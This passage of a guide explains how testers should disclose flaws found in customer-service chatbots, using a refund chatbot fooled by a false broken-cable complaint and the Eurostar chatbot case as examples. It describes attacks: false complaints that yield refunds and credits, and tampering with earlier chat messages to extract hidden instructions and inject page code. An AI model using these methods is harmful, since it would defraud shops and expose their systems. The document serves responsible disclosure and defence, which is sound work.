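The shop can confirm that no credits are outstanding only if someone tells it about the test. A tester with permission usually has a contact for this, but one without permission has to write to a stranger and admit to a false complaint, so the first message is worth writing carefully.

### Whom to tell first

The tester should tell the operator first, because the operator is losing the money and can act the same day. It can switch off the refund tool, lower the chatbot's refund limit, or send every refund to a manager. The vendor and the model provider usually can't cancel a voucher in the operator's accounts.

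The vendor comes next if the flaw seems to be in its software. Kaya and colleagues had to report the unchecked conversation records in eight chatbot plugins, and writing to eight developers was much easier than writing to the owners of about 8,000 websites. The team wrote to the developers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The developer of the most popular plugin had fixed the flaw by December. Another replied that some customers' setups relied on editing messages, and only added a warning to its logs. The other six had done nothing by the time the paper came out. Website owners who used one of those six plugins could have switched the chatbot off, but they would have needed someone to tell them to.

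The model provider needs to know if the same story also works on its model under other shops' instructions, which the tester can check in a simulated shop. The provider may not want the report, though. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies mentioned particular AI flaws, only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks (talking a model out of its rules) and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations (invented answers). The study left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website. A headphone shop is probably even less likely to have a policy that covers a chatbot that can be tricked.

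### What the report should contain

An employee who has never heard of red-teaming should be able to undo the test using only the tester's report. The tester should begin by admitting that the complaint was false, so that nobody keeps looking for the broken parcel, and then list the accounts, order numbers and times of every conversation, including those in which the chatbot refused. If an employee approved a refund, the tester should add that the employee had no way of knowing about the test.

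Suppose a tester buys a $5 cable from the headphone shop and tells its chatbot in three conversations that the cable arrived broken. The chatbot refuses the first time. The second time, it offers a $10 voucher, which the tester declines. The third time, it refunds the $5 and adds a $10 credit to the tester's account without asking for confirmation, and the tester stops. The report should account for each benefit separately.

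| Benefit | Time | Stage | Present state | Request to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 voucher | March 2, 10:20 | Offered | Declined in the chat | Close the case |
| $5 refund | March 2, 10:45 | Issued | On its way to the tester's card | Cancel it, or say how to repay it |
| $10 account credit | March 2, 10:45 | Issued | Unspent | Cancel it and confirm in writing |

The tester should also ask the shop to remove the three complaints from its records of faulty goods and from any data it uses to detect fraud.

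For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts on how to report AI flaws. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. An outsider often can't tell which model a shop's chatbot runs on, but can report the web page and the exact time, which should let the operator identify the model.

### Why 90 days is an awkward fit

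Security researchers have often given a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but that wait is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts Anthropic's standard wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. Anthropic reasons that when one AI model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can expect the bug to stay private for months.

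The policy concerns software bugs, but this reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot that can be persuaded, because a stranger with a complaint can find the flaw without an AI model.

There may be no single patch. The shop can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, the vendor can add a filter, and the model provider can train a model that is harder to fool, but these changes may only make a false story work less often. Longpre and colleagues point out that AI models have no clear line between an exploited state and an unexploited one. Users often can't see when a company has changed the model, so a tester whose story stops working may not know why.

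Small samples make it harder to tell whether the shop has fixed a flaw. If a story worked in three out of ten conversations, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 10% and the shop claims a fix but has changed nothing, ten new attempts will still all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Each retest also costs the shop money, so it is better for the shop to run the retests on its own test system and share the results.

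The same weakness may exist at hundreds of other shops. If the tester publishes as soon as the first shop is ready, the others have had no warning. If the tester waits for all of them, the public may never hear about it.

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce handles some of these problems by treating security vulnerabilities differently from flaws in a model's behaviour. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker could use to cause concrete harm and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally publishes these within 60 days of telling the developer. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just stop customers from choosing a safer product.

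A refund flaw is a bit of both. Perhaps nobody knows how to make a chatbot reliably see through false stories, but the shop can limit what the chatbot gives away, often within a day. The tester can therefore wait for the limit without waiting for a perfect chatbot. A reasonable timetable, which borrows some of its intervals from Anthropic, might look like this:

| When | What the tester does |
|---|---|
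| Same day | Declines or returns whatever they can, and sends the report |
| Day 7 | Writes again, through a second channel if there is one |
| Day 15 | Contacts a senior person, the vendor or an outside coordinator |
| Day 30 to 45 | Publishes the general finding, with the company's reply if it has sent one |
| 30 days after a fix | Publishes more detail, if readers need it |

A small shop that is working on the problem deserves more time. There is less reason to wait if strangers are already sharing the trick online, and Anthropic allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are using. The tester can also warn the public sooner if the chatbot is hurting customers, for example by promising refunds that never arrive. The warning doesn't have to explain how to get a refund.

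### One report for many companies

A tester who suspects that many companies share a flaw could spend weeks filling in forms. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises proposals from a paper by 34 authors that would make this easier. Testers would use a standard report that lists the system, the times, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. Developers would offer a safe harbour, accept anonymous reports and pay bounties for a wider range of flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company that needed it.

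The standard report would also state how often the bad output appears, which is sensible when the tester can easily run the model many times. A refund tester should instead report the count, such as one refund in three conversations, and let the shop measure the rate.

Some of these proposals now exist in practice. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The team then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields, which can send one report to several developers, coordinators and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. The team hasn't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

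FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, so a refund tester could use it to reach the model provider, though they would presumably still have to email the shop. They should be careful about which boxes they tick, because sending the report to a public database on the first day could publish the flaw before the shop has read about it.

Rules and legal protection have developed unevenly. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research covers only companies that adopt it. In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), with national versions due by September 30, 2026. To meet the standard, organisations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. This presumably includes a shop with a chatbot, but the standard isn't a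 legal requirement in itself. In the United States, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it examined.

### If nobody answers

Companies often don't reply to reports. One of the card issuers in Rashid and Rath's cashback study never answered them. A tester can look for a security.txt file, the standard file where a website lists its security contact, then try the legal department, the vendor or a named manager. The chatbot may well promise to pass the report on, but the tester has particular reason to doubt it.

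An outside coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help with security flaws, though it may not want a case about a chatbot that gives customers too much. If customers are losing money, a consumer regulator is a better choice. The tester should keep a record of every attempt to reach the company, and has no right to keep the company's money even if it never replies.

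### Eurostar and the accusation of blackmail

Even a company with a published reporting policy can lose a report. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* says that Ross Donald, who works for the British security firm Pen Test Partners, was planning a train trip from London in 2025 when he began to examine the chatbot on the website of the train operator Eurostar. Eurostar hadn't hired his firm but had a vulnerability disclosure programme that invited reports.

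*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four related flaws that Donald found, quoting his blog post at length. The system checked only the latest message in a conversation, so a visitor could alter earlier ones, much as in the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied. Donald used this to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions and the name of its model. He could also make it put web page code of his choice into his own chat window. Finally, the system didn't properly check conversation and message identifiers. Donald thought the last two flaws together might let an attacker put code into somebody else's chat, but he didn't try it.

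Donald reported the flaws on June 11 and wrote again on June 18, but got no answer either time. On July 7 his colleague Ken Munro sent a private LinkedIn message to Eurostar's head of security. About a week later Eurostar told them to use the disclosure programme, which they had already done. On July 31 they learned that Eurostar had no record of their report (*Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*). Eurostar had handed the programme to an outside company in the meantime, and Donald wondered "how many disclosures were lost during this process".

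According to the researchers, a Eurostar security executive suggested during these exchanges that their continued attempts to get attention could be seen as blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports Donald's reply, in his post, that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody had made one.

Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first email. Pen Test Partners published its findings on December 22, 194 days after that email and well beyond a 90-day wait. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald wrote that he still didn't know whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". Eurostar told City AM that it had dealt promptly with any issues and that the chatbot had no access to other systems or sensitive customer data (City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers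 exposed*).

In *eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, a developer of the language-model testing tool Promptfoo, argues that Pen Test Partners overstated its findings. Most of them weren't vulnerabilities, mldangelo says, because Donald hadn't reached anyone else's data or made the system do anything unauthorised. This is a fair objection to the word "vulnerability", but it doesn't excuse losing the report. It also helps refund testers, because mldangelo lists issuing refunds among the things that would have made the flaws real vulnerabilities.

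### Never attach a condition

Eurostar's executive mentioned blackmail even though Donald wasn't holding a ticket or a voucher. A tester who writes to a shop while holding $100 of its money is in a much weaker position. Kraken accused CertiK of extortion when CertiK was holding nearly $3 million of the exchange's money.

Researchers should never make a report conditional on payment, or the return of a benefit conditional on the company's response. A message such as "We will send back the $100 once you have confirmed the flaw" withholds the shop's own money to pressure it into answering. A better message would be "We have a $100 refund that belongs to you. Please tell us where to send it. The attached report explains how we got it." The shop should get the money even if it never reads the report.

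The same applies to a publication date. A tester who writes "We plan to publish on April 16" is telling the company how long it has. Adding "unless we can agree on a reward" makes the message a threat, even if the tester only wanted to ask about a bounty. Where a bounty programme exists, the tester can submit the report through it and let the company decide whether to offer a reward. The tester's decision about whether to name the shop shouldn't depend on what it pays either.

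### Whether to name the company

If a tester names the company, its customers can check what its chatbot has promised them, regulators can investigate, and the company can answer the claim in public. An article about "a major European airline" casts suspicion on every major European airline and lets the airline responsible keep quiet.

The case against naming the company is unusually strong for refund flaws, because copying one may take no technical skill. The Watsonville dealership's chatbot drew a crowd after people posted screenshots of it. If an article led 50 readers to get $20 each from a named shop, the shop would lose $1,000. A small shop that makes $50 of profit a day would need 20 days to earn that back, while a large chain that makes $500,000 a day would need about three minutes.

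Kaya and colleagues called the plugins they studied P1 to P17, which made it harder for attackers to find the weak ones. But without the names, a shop owner who reads the paper can't easily tell whether to replace their own plugin.

Whether to name the company depends mainly on who is being harmed. If the chatbot cheats customers, they need the name, even if the company is small. If it only gives away too much of a small shop's money, the public can learn nearly everything useful without the name. It is reasonable to name a large company once it has limited the refunds or had a fair chance to do so. A tester who promises anonymity needs to check the report for details that could identify the shop, such as an unusual product or the colours of a chat window.

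### What to show

Readers will want to see the conversation, and a single screenshot can mislead them. For example, a screenshot of a chatbot agreeing to sell a car for $1 is misleading if it leaves out the earlier message telling the chatbot to agree with everything. The tester should therefore disclose any false statements and the number of refusals, and remove the names of employees and other customers.

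The tester can usually leave the exact wording that produced a refund out of the article and write something like "We falsely said that a cable had arrived broken," which describes the method without supplying a script. Withholding the wording is less useful if that description is enough to repeat the trick, which gives the tester another reason to delay publication until the shop has limited its refunds. Other researchers may need the full text to check the work, and the tester can share it with them privately.

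The operator should get the full text of the conversations, since it probably has them in its logs anyway. Transluce sometimes withholds some of its attack wording so it can later check whether a fix works on more than the examples it disclosed. A refund tester can keep a few untried variants for the same purpose, but needs the shop's permission before using them.

A published report should never show live voucher codes, even partly covered. It is safest to leave out cancelled codes too, because a cancellation can fail and a code's pattern may help someone guess others.

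For the $5 cable, the published article could include a paragraph like this:

> We tested the refund chatbot of a small online shop, which we are not naming, without its permission. On March 2 we bought a $5 cable and falsely told the chatbot in three separate conversations that it had arrived broken. A person typed every message. The chatbot refused once. It offered us a $10 voucher, which we declined. In the last conversation, it issued a $5 refund and a $10 account credit, and we stopped. We told the shop the same day. It cancelled the credit, which we had not spent, on March 4. The refund reached our card on March 11, and we repaid the $5 on March 12. We kept only the cable, which we had paid for. An employee spent about 20 minutes on our report, and the shop declined our offer to pay for that time. It now requires an employee to approve every refund. Three conversations are too few to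 show how often the chatbot would have paid.
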